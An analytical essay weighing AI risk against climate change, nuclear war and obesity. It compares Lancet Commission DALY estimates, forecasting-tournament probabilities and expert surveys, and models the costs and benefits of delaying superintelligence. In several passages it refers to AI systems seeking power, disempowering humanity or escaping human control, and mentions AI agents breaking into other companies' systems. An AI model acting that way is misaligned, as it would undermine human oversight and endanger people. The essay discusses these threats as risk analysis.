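A funder deciding whether money would do more good against AI risk or climate change has to estimate the harm from both in the same unit. In October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*, estimated how many years of healthy life people could save by 2100 if they dealt well with each threat. The estimates were 10.4 billion years for AI, 1.89 billion for climate change and 23.1 billion for obesity.

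Taken at face value, these figures imply that AI is more than five times as important as climate change and less than half as important as obesity. But Toby Ord estimates that the existential risk from AI is a hundred times that from climate change, and the World Economic Forum's survey of experts ranks extreme weather above AI. Much of the disagreement arises because these sources measure different things.

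### How the commission chose 17 threats

Christopher Murray and Natalia Kanem led the commission. Murray directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and Kanem is a former head of the UN Population Fund. They and their colleagues considered hundreds of diseases, social conditions and other dangers in 204 countries and territories.

The unit they used is the DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. A Greek report, HealthStat's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία*, gives the three tests that a threat had to pass. It had to be capable of costing at least a billion DALYs by 2100, researchers had to have enough data to model it, and policy had to be able to make a real difference. For scale, Kanem said at the launch that COVID-19 cost roughly 500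 million DALYs, according to Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*

The commission did not choose its 17 threats by size alone. It left out coronary heart disease and some cancers because they already get plenty of political attention and money, according to *A mesterséges intelligenciától a néma gyilkosokig* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The commission does not seem to have applied this test of neglectedness evenly, since climate change also gets a lot of attention and stayed on the list.

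AI was a late addition. When IHME (2022) announced the project that December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, it named pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and drug-resistant microbes, along with "other prominent health threats that emerge". Adding AI was sensible, but a list meant to cover the rest of the century had missed one of its two most extreme dangers less than four years before publication, so it may well be missing others.

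### From a probability to years of healthy life

For each threat the commission modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one, then compared the DALYs lost in each between 2025 and 2100. It calls the difference "amenable", meaning that good policy could prevent it. For a disaster that may never happen, the researchers multiply the harm by the probability:

avoidable loss = (probability × harm in the worse future) − (probability × harm in the better future)

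As an invented example, suppose a nuclear war would cause 300 billion DALYs, and its chance of happening by 2100 is 4 per cent under bad policies and 1 per cent under good ones. The expected loss is 12 billion DALYs under bad policies and 3 billion under good ones, so the avoidable loss is 9 billion. The commission's actual estimate for nuclear conflict is 9.35 billion avoidable DALYs and 133 million avoidable deaths.

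The figure of 133 million deaths from nuclear war is an average over many possible futures with no war and a few in which billions die, mostly of hunger after soot blocks the sunlight. Portfolio estimates that almost a third of the loss would fall on sub-Saharan Africa, though no country there has nuclear weapons. The region's food supply is fragile and its people are young, and a child's death adds more DALYs than a pensioner's.

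The commission measures harm in DALYs, which do not count people who would never be born, and it does not argue for this ethical choice. On this scale, the death of everyone is about ten times as bad as the death of a tenth of humanity. A funder who shares Parfit's view of extinction would have to multiply part of the AI and nuclear figures by an enormous number and leave the obesity figure unchanged.

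### Why only two threats have "extinction potential"

The commission ranked nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI above the other 15 threats because only these two carry what Kanem called a "non-zero risk of human extinction during this very century".

The commission accepted that an asteroid or a supervolcano could also cause extinction, but left both out because they are so unlikely before 2100. A "non-zero" chance was therefore not enough for inclusion. In practice, a threat had to be able to kill everyone, and informed people had to think the chance this century was worth worrying about.

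Climate change failed the test partly because the cut-off was 2100. Portfolio reports that the commissioners think warming could become an extinction threat in its own right after that date, which is a stronger claim than the evidence on habitability supports. If the commission had chosen 2200, its pyramid might have had three threats at the top.

Natural pandemics are also in the lower group. Engineered pandemics have no separate entry, and the commission includes pathogens that people design with the help of AI in the AI category.

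### Do the figures measure the same thing?

All three headline figures are in DALYs, but the researchers produced them in different ways.

For climate change, the commission compared warming of 4.4°C with warming of 1.8°C. Most of the 1.89 billion DALYs come from heat and from fine particles released by fossil fuels and wildfires. Malaria lowers the total slightly, because parts of West and Central Africa would become too hot for it. The commission left out mass migration, rising seas, drought and wars between states because it had no reliable global models of them or no clear statistical evidence. Those are the ways climate change might bring down societies, so the figure has almost no bearing on the scientific dispute about collapse.

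The figure is therefore too low as an estimate of all the harm from 4.4°C of warming. But it is probably too high as an estimate of the harm from heat and air pollution that policy can still prevent, because UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming under current policies. If damage rose linearly with temperature, limiting warming to 1.8°C instead of 2.8°C would avert about 730 million DALYs, and fewer if damage grows faster at higher temperatures. Nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

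For AI, the commission multiplied an enormous harm by a small probability. The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* describes the result as accounting for both impact and probability. The climate figure appears not to have been multiplied by the probability that warming reaches 4.4°C, so it describes what would happen if emissions followed a bad path.

The label "malicious use" is also misleading. The category includes cyberattacks on hospitals and banks and mass political deepfakes, but also AI errors that end up in medical guidelines without any malice. It also covers AI that sets its own subgoals and comes to seek to disempower or eliminate humans, which the report calls "loss of control" in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*.

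The loss-of-control part of the AI figure is hard to reconcile with the idea of avoidable loss. The commission thinks governments can limit attacks on infrastructure through security rules, and engineered pathogens by requiring companies to screen DNA orders. But it says ordinary policy can do very little about loss of control. If so, loss of control should add little to the AI figure, however likely it is. If AI safety research can reduce the danger, the avoidable loss could be much larger.

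Obesity is the best-documented of the three. The 23.1 billion DALYs cover obesity, poor diet and inactivity, which together are the leading threat in 154 of the 204 countries and territories. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* says the figures for AI and obesity are about the same, but the AI figure is less than half as large. More importantly, CNN is right that researchers can observe obesity's effects, while the AI figure is theoretical because no malicious AI event has happened on a global scale.

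Climate change resembles obesity in this respect. Mail & Guardian's *Climate change puts SA’s young and old at greater risk from extreme heat* (2026) reports an estimate by the Lancet Countdown, a separate yearly project, that heat killed 540,800 people a year between 2016 and 2023. The researchers attributed 68 per cent of those deaths to human-caused warming, or about three million over the eight years. A funder who is reluctant to gamble may prefer preventing some of those deaths to an option that would save more lives in expectation but will most likely save none.

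The figures also overlap, so adding them up would probably count some deaths twice. The commission lists AI that launches nuclear weapons as one way a nuclear conflict could start, and it also counts autonomous and nuclear weapons under AI. Smoke from coal falls under both climate change and air pollution, which is another of the 17 threats.

The commission chose a common unit so that people could compare threats, and a finance minister who reads "10.4" next to "1.89" will see a ranking. An editorial in *The Lancet* fairly described the aim, though, as prompting action and not ranking threats. Murray said that governments must address all 17 threats together because they are connected.

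Murray also warned that delay will postpone the costs and increase them. That may be true, but the DALY figures cannot show it. To measure urgency, the researchers would have to rerun each model with good policies starting in, say, 2030, and see how much of the avoidable loss had become unavoidable.

### Estimating disasters that have never happened

Researchers can estimate the risk of natural pandemics by counting past outbreaks. The commission used a database of 61 large outbreaks going back to 1600 and found that moderate outbreaks have become much rarer since the 1950s, but the worst ones, which would kill more than three million people in a population of today's size, have not.

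No war between nuclear powers has ended civilisation, so researchers estimate the risk from near misses. The commission found records of 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, or one close call every three years. Turning that rate into a risk of war requires a guess at how likely each close call was to end in one. The risk over 75 years is about 2.5 per cent if that chance was one in a thousand, 22 per cent if it was one in a hundred, and 93 per cent if it was one in ten.

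If each close call had carried a one in ten chance of nuclear war, the world would have had only about an 11 per cent chance of avoiding it for those 63 years, so that guess is probably too high. Peace was likely under either of the other two guesses, so the absence of a nuclear war hardly helps to choose between them.

*When Communication Enables Catastrophe* uses a more careful version of this method, in which the risk changes over time. It estimates that a civilisation that keeps its nuclear weapons on high alert has a roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed by nuclear war. The risk appears to have fallen a lot since the Cold War, but too little time has passed since then to say how high it is now.

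Some researchers estimate the risk from AI by breaking the disaster into steps and giving each a probability that assumes the previous steps have happened. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a 65 per cent chance that people would be able to build powerful AI agents by 2070, 80 per cent that they would have strong incentives to do so, and 40 per cent that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. He then gave a 65 per cent chance that some systems would seek power in harmful ways, 40 per cent that they would disempower humanity, and 95 per cent that this would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying all six gives about a 5 per cent chance of such a catastrophe.

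Splitting the estimate into steps lets a critic say which one is wrong, but small changes to the numbers compound. If each of the six numbers were a fifth lower, the answer would fall to about 1.3 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

### The tournament behind the AI figure

The Lancet Commission had no record of AI catastrophes to model, so it took its probabilities from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran from June to October 2022. Anderson reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts took part, while Hadshar and the institute report 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

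Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the organisers wanted both experts, who had studied the dangers, and superforecasters, who had proved their accuracy, though only over short periods.

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them within their own group, later in teams that combined both groups, and again after reading another team's arguments. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, they also rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other participants would say. This gives people a reason to take the question seriously, but a forecaster can win that reward by knowing the common opinion, even if it is wrong.

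These were the median probabilities by 2100, where a catastrophe means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years:

| Danger | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, while experts thought AI was more likely to do so. But both groups thought AI was at least three times as likely as either of the other two risks to kill everyone. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, while an AI system trying to kill everyone might not.

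Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the groups. Individual answers also varied widely around the medians, and the commission wrote of "wide divergence" on AI.

The expected loss depends heavily on which group a funder believes. A very rough estimate might assume that extinction would kill ten billion people with 45 healthy years left each, a loss of 450 billion DALYs, and that a lesser catastrophe would cause a tenth of that loss. On those assumptions, the superforecasters' probabilities give an expected loss of about 2.6 billion DALYs, and the experts' give about 17.6 billion. The commission did not make this calculation, but its own figure of 10.4 billion lies between the two.

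The superforecasters' estimates put AI only slightly above the commission's figure of 1.89 billion DALYs for climate change. If governments could prevent half of the AI risk, the avoidable loss would be 1.3 billion DALYs, and AI would rank below climate change. With the experts' estimates, AI would still rank far above climate change. The ranking in the best-known comparison of 2026 therefore depends on a disagreement from 2022 that the participants could not resolve.

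### Which group was more accurate?

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-term questions that had come due and found no significant overall difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. But participants had tended to overestimate progress in climate technology.

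This gives some reason to raise the superforecasters' AI estimate, but it is hard to say by how much. People who expected capable AI in 2070 and now expect it in 2035 should allow for the extra time it would have to do harm before 2100. If they doubted that capable AI would kill anyone, though, the earlier date should change their estimate little. The institute also found that participants who were more accurate on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction, so short-term accuracy does not show whose long-term view to trust.

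A more serious problem is that participants made these forecasts before the release of ChatGPT and four years before AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, could replace them. The institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely it is that a catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity, and how likely AI is to cause one directly. Because the same people answered both questions, their answers show how much of their total worry is about AI.

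### What other experts say

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at one in ten for AI, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his AI figure were three times too high and his climate figure three times too low, AI would still be about eleven times as likely as climate change to cause such a catastrophe.

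AI safety specialists are even more worried. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in the field, the median estimate of the risk of catastrophe from AI was 25 per cent. Anderson notes that Dario Amodei gave the same figure in 2025 for the chance of things going "really, really badly", though Amodei now declines to give a number. Anderson also notes that Elon Musk has put the chance of annihilation at 20 per cent.

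Willis and colleagues at RAND described the likelihood, consequences and quality of evidence for each hazard in their report to the American government, but did not combine them into a single ranking. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, also treats each danger separately in its 2026 report. The Earth Commission, a group of scientists, some of whom contributed to that report, says in its summary that the risks differ in likelihood but that any of them could devastate large parts of the world. Separate assessments give a funder less help in choosing between risks, but they avoid presenting a guess as a precise number.

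The World Economic Forum ranks 33 risks by asking experts how severe each would be. In its 2026 report, extreme weather came fourth over the next two years and first over the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk.

| Source | Who judged | What they estimated | AI | Climate change | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
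| Lancet Commission, 2026 | Health researchers, using the tournament for AI and nuclear war | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 | 10.4 billion | 1.89 billion | 9.35 billion |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% | – | 4% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Subject experts | Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% | – | 8% |
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
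| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 59 people in the field | Catastrophe from AI | 25% | – | – |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Experts from business, government and elsewhere | Rank by severity over two years | 30th | 4th (extreme weather) | – |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | The same experts | Rank by severity over ten years | 5th | 1st (extreme weather) | – |

### Why the rankings disagree

Ord and the World Economic Forum asked different questions, which explains most of the contradiction between them. Ord counted only outcomes from which humanity would never recover, so a heatwave that killed a million people would not affect his figure for climate change unless it helped cause such an outcome. According to AccuWeather's *The people paid to spot risks see high chance of ‘global catastrophe’*, an earlier edition of the Forum's report defined a global risk as an event that would harm a significant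 proportion of the world's economic output, population or natural resources. A bad year of floods and droughts could meet that definition, so Ord and the Forum's respondents could both be right.

The Forum also lists extreme weather, critical change to Earth systems and biodiversity loss as separate risks. It lists AI, misinformation and cyber insecurity separately too, although AI makes the last two worse. A respondent who fears AI mainly as a source of false information may have chosen misinformation, which ranked second for the next two years and fourth for the next ten.

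The period covered matters even when the question stays the same, as AI's move from 30th to fifth shows. Differences in period can also make estimates look more alike than they are. Evan Hubinger puts the risk of extinction by AI at more than 10 per cent over ten years, while the tournament experts put it at 3 per cent over 78 years. His estimate is over three times theirs, but if the risk were constant within each period, his yearly risk would be about 27 times as high. A constant risk is not realistic for AI, because most of the danger may come in a short transition, but the two estimates clearly imply very different levels of risk.

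Estimates also depend on what the people making them assume others will do. Ord put the total for all existential risks at one in six, allowing for the chance that humanity starts to take them seriously. He thought it would be about one in three without that response. The commission's climate figure measures the gap between a future with hardly any climate policy and one with a lot. Comparing Ord's AI figure with the commission's climate figure would therefore set the danger that remains after people have responded against the benefit of responding.

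The choice of respondents affects the results most for AI. Few people spend their careers on AI safety unless they already think AI is dangerous, so a survey of the field's leaders will find high estimates whether or not the danger is high. The tournament had a milder form of this problem, since far more of its experts than its superforecasters had attended events run by the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted concern about AI. Superforecasters have the opposite weakness. They learn to assume that dramatic change is rare, which helps them forecast next year's elections but may mislead them about a technology with no precedent. The Forum's respondents come mostly from business, and many probably think first of disrupted supply chains.

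Averaging such groups does not remove their biases, because nobody knows how large each bias is. A funder can instead check which conclusions hold across the different groups. Ord and both of the tournament's groups rank AI above nuclear war as a cause of permanent catastrophe or extinction this century, and no group of experts here ranks climate change above AI on that measure. The ranking by the number of people who die or lose healthy years before 2100 is much less certain. It could reverse if a funder trusts the superforecasters, or if someone manages to count the famines and wars that the commission left out of its climate figure.

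## Are other crises a reason to slow AI down or to speed it up?

Rankings that compare AI with climate change usually count AI only as a danger. But advanced AI might also help cure diseases, cut emissions or prevent wars, and some people who expect this argue that the world's other crises are a reason to build it sooner.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made this argument in October 2024, when an interviewer asked whether the world could meet AI's energy demands and still keep to its climate goals. He answered that the world would miss the goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it" (ITPro, *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*). A month earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he expected from AI (Elsayed-Ali, 2025).

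Bostrom makes a broader case that waiting for superintelligence is itself dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he argues that without superintelligence such deaths will continue and the world will remain exposed to war and new weapons. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient will probably survive any given day without it, but the risk of dying grows the longer the patient waits.

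In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus points out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies. That is a reason to check his argument carefully by comparing the harms and benefits of delaying AI.

### What a year's delay costs

Delaying superintelligence by a year lowers the total risk if

fall in AI risk during the year > yearly background risk × share of it that AI would remove

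Suppose, with invented numbers, that war, pandemics and other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe each year, and that superintelligence would halve it. Delaying superintelligence by a year then adds 0.05 percentage points of risk. If researchers use the year to lower the risk from AI by 0.2 points, the total risk falls by 0.15 points and the delay is worthwhile. If they lower it by only 0.02 points, the total risk rises by 0.03 points and the delay is a mistake.

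Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, uses the same reasoning to work out when to stop waiting. In one example, the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, superintelligence would remove all of it, and safety research lowers the risk from AI by a tenth each year. A year of waiting would then cut a 20 per cent risk from AI by two percentage points, but a 1 per cent risk by only 0.1 points, which is no more than the background risk for that year. Waiting therefore reduces the overall risk until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1 per cent, which would take about 28 years from a starting point of 20 per cent.

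A government that fears for its own survival would launch AI much sooner. In the same model, if it thought it had a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, it would launch at an AI risk of about 9 per cent. Binder therefore worries that publishing a safety technique could backfire by making AI safe enough for a frightened government to launch but not safe enough for everyone else.

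Climate change adds very little to the case for speed if the aim is to prevent existential catastrophe. Toby Ord estimates a one in a thousand chance that climate change causes such a catastrophe over a century, or about 0.001 percentage points a year. Even if superintelligence removed all of that risk, a year's delay would be worth it as long as it lowered the risk from AI by more than 0.001 percentage points. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, about thirty times as high, so the argument for speeding up AI to protect humanity's survival is stronger when it focuses on pandemics.

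### How much safety a year would buy

The other side of the formula is harder to estimate because nobody has measured how much a year of safety research lowers the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what follows from this uncertainty, using a model in which an AI company divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The company faces a state risk from each month that it runs a powerful model and a step risk from each advance to a stronger one. In this model, delay helps only through what safety researchers discover in the meantime. If they discover nothing, delay increases the total risk, because the company takes the same steps and spends more months exposed to the state risk.

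Gan's main scenario uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that going from automated programming to AI better than top human experts would take 18 months at full speed. In the group's worked example, this carries a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control. To keep the risk below about 1 per cent a month, researchers would have to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. With all the company's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. If competition from rivals allows a delay of at most a year, the company has 30 months. Safety research must therefore be at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes for any plan to meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

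In this scenario, the company does best by starting with safety research. Its computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts developing stronger models a year late, it can keep to the originally planned pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can then use much of the rest for safety. One plan of this kind leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe even when safety research is much less productive than assumed. Customers lose about 13 per cent of the value of the company's services over five years.

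These figures depend on the 75 per cent, which is a judgement, not a measurement. If the risk at full speed were 1 per cent, even perfect safety research could lower it by only one percentage point. People who disagree about whether to delay AI may therefore agree about climate change, war and disease, and differ only on how dangerous AI is and how quickly research can make it safer.

### Counting the deaths of people alive today

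Delay is much harder to justify for someone who counts only people already alive and expects superintelligence to end ageing. In Bostrom's model, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, and a successful launch would cut this to 1 in 1,400. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, a year's delay increases life expectancy only if it lowers that chance by more than about 2.2 percentage points. The reduction of 0.2 points that was enough to justify waiting in the invented example would be far too small here.

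This threshold is probably too high even if superintelligence would do all that Bostrom expects. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The model's rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent, is more than three times as high because the model spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people now alive are young enough to live for decades. At the actual death rate, a year's delay would be justified if it lowered the risk from AI by about 0.6 percentage points. A year of research that cut the risk from 10 to 9 per cent would therefore be worth waiting for, though Bostrom's model would reject the delay.

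In Bostrom's own calculations, an immediate launch is not always best. When the initial risk is high, the best delay is usually between one and nine years. It is shorter if safety research goes very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small, or if it goes slowly, because waiting reduces the risk little while people continue to die. In a version of the model where safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before wide use. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

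An obvious weakness of the plan is that a company would have to pause just when its system was most valuable and its rivals were presumably close behind. Bostrom thinks the length of that pause may be easier to influence than the date when the system becomes possible. But he warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or into secret military programmes.

People would also disagree about the best launch date. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours launching earlier. Some of them might still prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake. In a reply to critics, Bostrom wrote that he would not necessarily endorse the view that only existing people matter, and that he was studying one part of a larger moral question. Someone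 who agrees with Parfit about future generations would see 62 million deaths as a terrible loss, but a small one compared with a risk to everyone who might ever live.

### How much risk is prosperity worth?

Faster economic growth is another possible benefit of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year.

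The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of income improved people's lives by about the same amount, a risk of up to 35 per cent would be acceptable. But for most people, each doubling would probably bring a smaller improvement than the last. Under one common assumption, in which well-being approaches a ceiling as income rises, the highest acceptable risk falls to 4.9 per cent. Even infinite income would raise it only to 7.1 per cent, because well-being could not exceed the ceiling.

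Better medicine changes the result much more than wealth does. If AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra income does. The argument for speed is therefore much stronger when it relies on curing diseases than when it relies on making rich countries richer, provided that AI can extend lives that far.

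Jones mostly compares using AI with never using it, and acknowledges that waiting may be better while research can still lower the risk. For example, a 20 per cent risk is below the 29 per cent limit, but if another year of research would cut it to 15 per cent, waiting would probably be better. The model also counts the death of a tenth of humanity and a one in ten chance of extinction as equally bad. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk.

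### Does faster progress shorten the dangerous period?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slower progress may not be safer. Their simplest model assumes that the yearly risk depends on which technologies the world has. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world must pass through a stage with a risk of 0.2 per cent a year before better technology makes it safe. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 4.9 per cent. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because even a small yearly risk will lead to catastrophe if it continues for long enough.

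The later stages might be safer because richer societies can afford more protection. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they should be willing to give up more income for safety. Total risk could then rise before falling, as some kinds of pollution have in rich countries.

But those countries often cleaned up pollution that harmed their own citizens. A country that pays to reduce a global risk shares the benefit with everyone, so it has an incentive to let others pay. Global carbon dioxide emissions have not fallen, though the world is far richer than it was in 1990.

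The argument for speed also assumes that all technologies advance together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival, otherwise positive, falls to zero. If AI safeguards are improving more slowly than AI capabilities, the AI race is closer to this example than to balanced progress.

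Speed has an ambiguous effect on step risks, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner told a meeting of economists in January 2025. If building superintelligence carried a 5 per cent risk whichever year it happened, building it sooner would bring the danger forward without changing its size.

According to the December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster progress makes the world both richer and safer, but above it, people have to trade safety for income. The paper does not show that AI is currently developing too slowly. 2PM's commentary on the work, *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026), goes further than the research by concluding that slowing technological progress usually makes the failure of civilisation more likely.

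### Would AI cut emissions or add to them?

Schmidt's bet depends on AI cutting more emissions than it adds. In *Green and intelligent* (2025), the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated that AI could cut yearly emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035 through changes in electricity, road vehicles, and meat and dairy. They expected data centres to add only 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Their estimate assumes that AI helps cleaner products improve and spread faster.

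The International Energy Agency was more cautious in *Energy and AI*. It estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 per cent in 2035. That would be more than data centres emit but far less than climate goals require, and the agency saw no momentum towards such wide use. Both studies describe what AI could do if companies and governments used it well.

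Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, reach the opposite conclusion because they also count AI's effect on the whole economy. They added AI to DICE, a well-known model of how economic growth and the climate affect each other. In one scenario, AI raises growth modestly, as computers and the internet did, and in the other it starts a new industrial revolution.

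| Result in the model | No AI | Modest growth from AI | New industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth per person, late this century | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Carbon dioxide emitted in 2100, billion tonnes | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gains lost to climate costs, weak climate policy | – | about a fifth | about a quarter |
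| The same share with the best carbon tax | – | 3.6% | 1.1% |

People who produce and consume more also use more energy, and computing equipment causes emissions too. The model allows for AI making the economy less carbon-intensive and for better forecasts reducing the damage from extreme weather. With weak climate policy, AI applications would have to cut carbon emissions per unit of output by about 28 per cent to cancel the extra emissions from modest growth, and by about 90 per cent to cancel those from an industrial revolution.

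The result relies on several assumptions that people who expect more from AI could reject. The emissions in the table assume a carbon price that started at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5 per cent a year. The industrial revolution scenario reaches 4.2°C of warming in 2100. That implies about 3.4°C without AI, which is already more than UNEP expects under current policies. The model also has no separate energy industry, so it cannot show what would happen if AI invented a source of power cheaper than coal in every country. Altman hopes for roughly that outcome, but it is hard to quantify.

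The results with a carbon tax matter most for Schmidt's argument, which treated AI as a substitute for climate goals that Schmidt expected the world to miss. Ye and colleagues find that AI does much more harm to the climate when governments neglect those goals. In their model, good climate policy removes nearly all of this harm and even makes it worthwhile to invest more in AI, because a less damaged economy earns more from it. Elsayed-Ali reports that the emissions of Google and Microsoft had already risen by 48 and about 29 per cent over several years, though both companies promote AI as a tool for sustainability.

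Climate change gives little reason to speed AI up, even on a very optimistic forecast of what AI could do. UNEP estimates that every five years of carbon dioxide emissions add 0.1°C of warming. A year's delay would therefore add about 0.02°C, even if superintelligence could end all of those emissions on the day it arrived. That warming would do real harm, but it is small compared with the extra 0.8°C that fast growth could bring without climate policy.

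### How AI can make other dangers worse

AI can raise the risks of war, disease and political breakdown, although the case for speed usually assumes that it would lower them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that even systems far weaker than superintelligence can raise such risks. If two powerful states believe they are in an AI race, they may stop cooperating on other problems, neglect safety and build autonomous weapons, all of which make war between them more likely. Surveillance systems give governments more power over citizens, while governments struggle to control the largest technology companies. For example, when Australia proposed in 2021 to make Facebook pay for news, the company restricted the country's news outlets on its site.

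These are plausible causes of harm, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen did not try to measure them or weigh them against the ways AI could reduce risk.

The clearest example is nuclear war. Leaders who receive a warning of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide whether it is real. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. An AI system could analyse such a warning faster, but if military planners then expected a faster response, people would have less time to question the warning as Petrov did. Attackers could also use AI to break into command systems or spread false reports during a crisis.

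*AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a declaration about these dangers in Rome on 16 July 2026. The declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), demands that no automated system ever make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems, checks on whether outsiders could manipulate those systems, and more time for leaders to decide.

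The declaration does not bind any government or define "reckless". A rule that a human must make the final decision may also achieve little if that person has only five minutes to decide and a computer has made a confident recommendation. More time to decide would help whether a false warning came from an AI system, a faulty satellite or a human mistake.

AI could increase biological risk by helping people without much training design or produce a dangerous pathogen. Companies could stop some of these attempts by screening DNA orders, as well as some made without AI. Political risk is harder to isolate. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly argues that false information destroys the trust that treaties and their verification depend on. Climate agreements need some of the same trust, because countries are less willing to cut emissions if they think others are cheating.

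These effects complicate the delay formula because the background risk may change during a delay. Bostrom warns that systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons, or raise the stakes between rival states until they go to war. He sees this as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist, but it is equally a reason to restrict their most dangerous uses during the pause.

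Such restrictions could matter as much as a change in the overall speed of AI. Suppose that a quarter of the hypothetical background risk of 0.1 per cent a year comes from nuclear war, and that careless use of AI in command systems would double the nuclear risk. A treaty that prevented this would avoid 0.025 percentage points of risk a year, half of what a year's delay added in the same example, without postponing any medicine or clean technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who are generally sympathetic to fast progress, likewise think that promoting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all technology.

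The Rome declaration goes further and asks governments and companies to enable a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI. Unlike a ban on automated nuclear launches, a slowdown could postpone cures as well as dangers, so its supporters also need to show that safety researchers would use the time well.

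## What does a sense of emergency do to laws, budgets and institutions?

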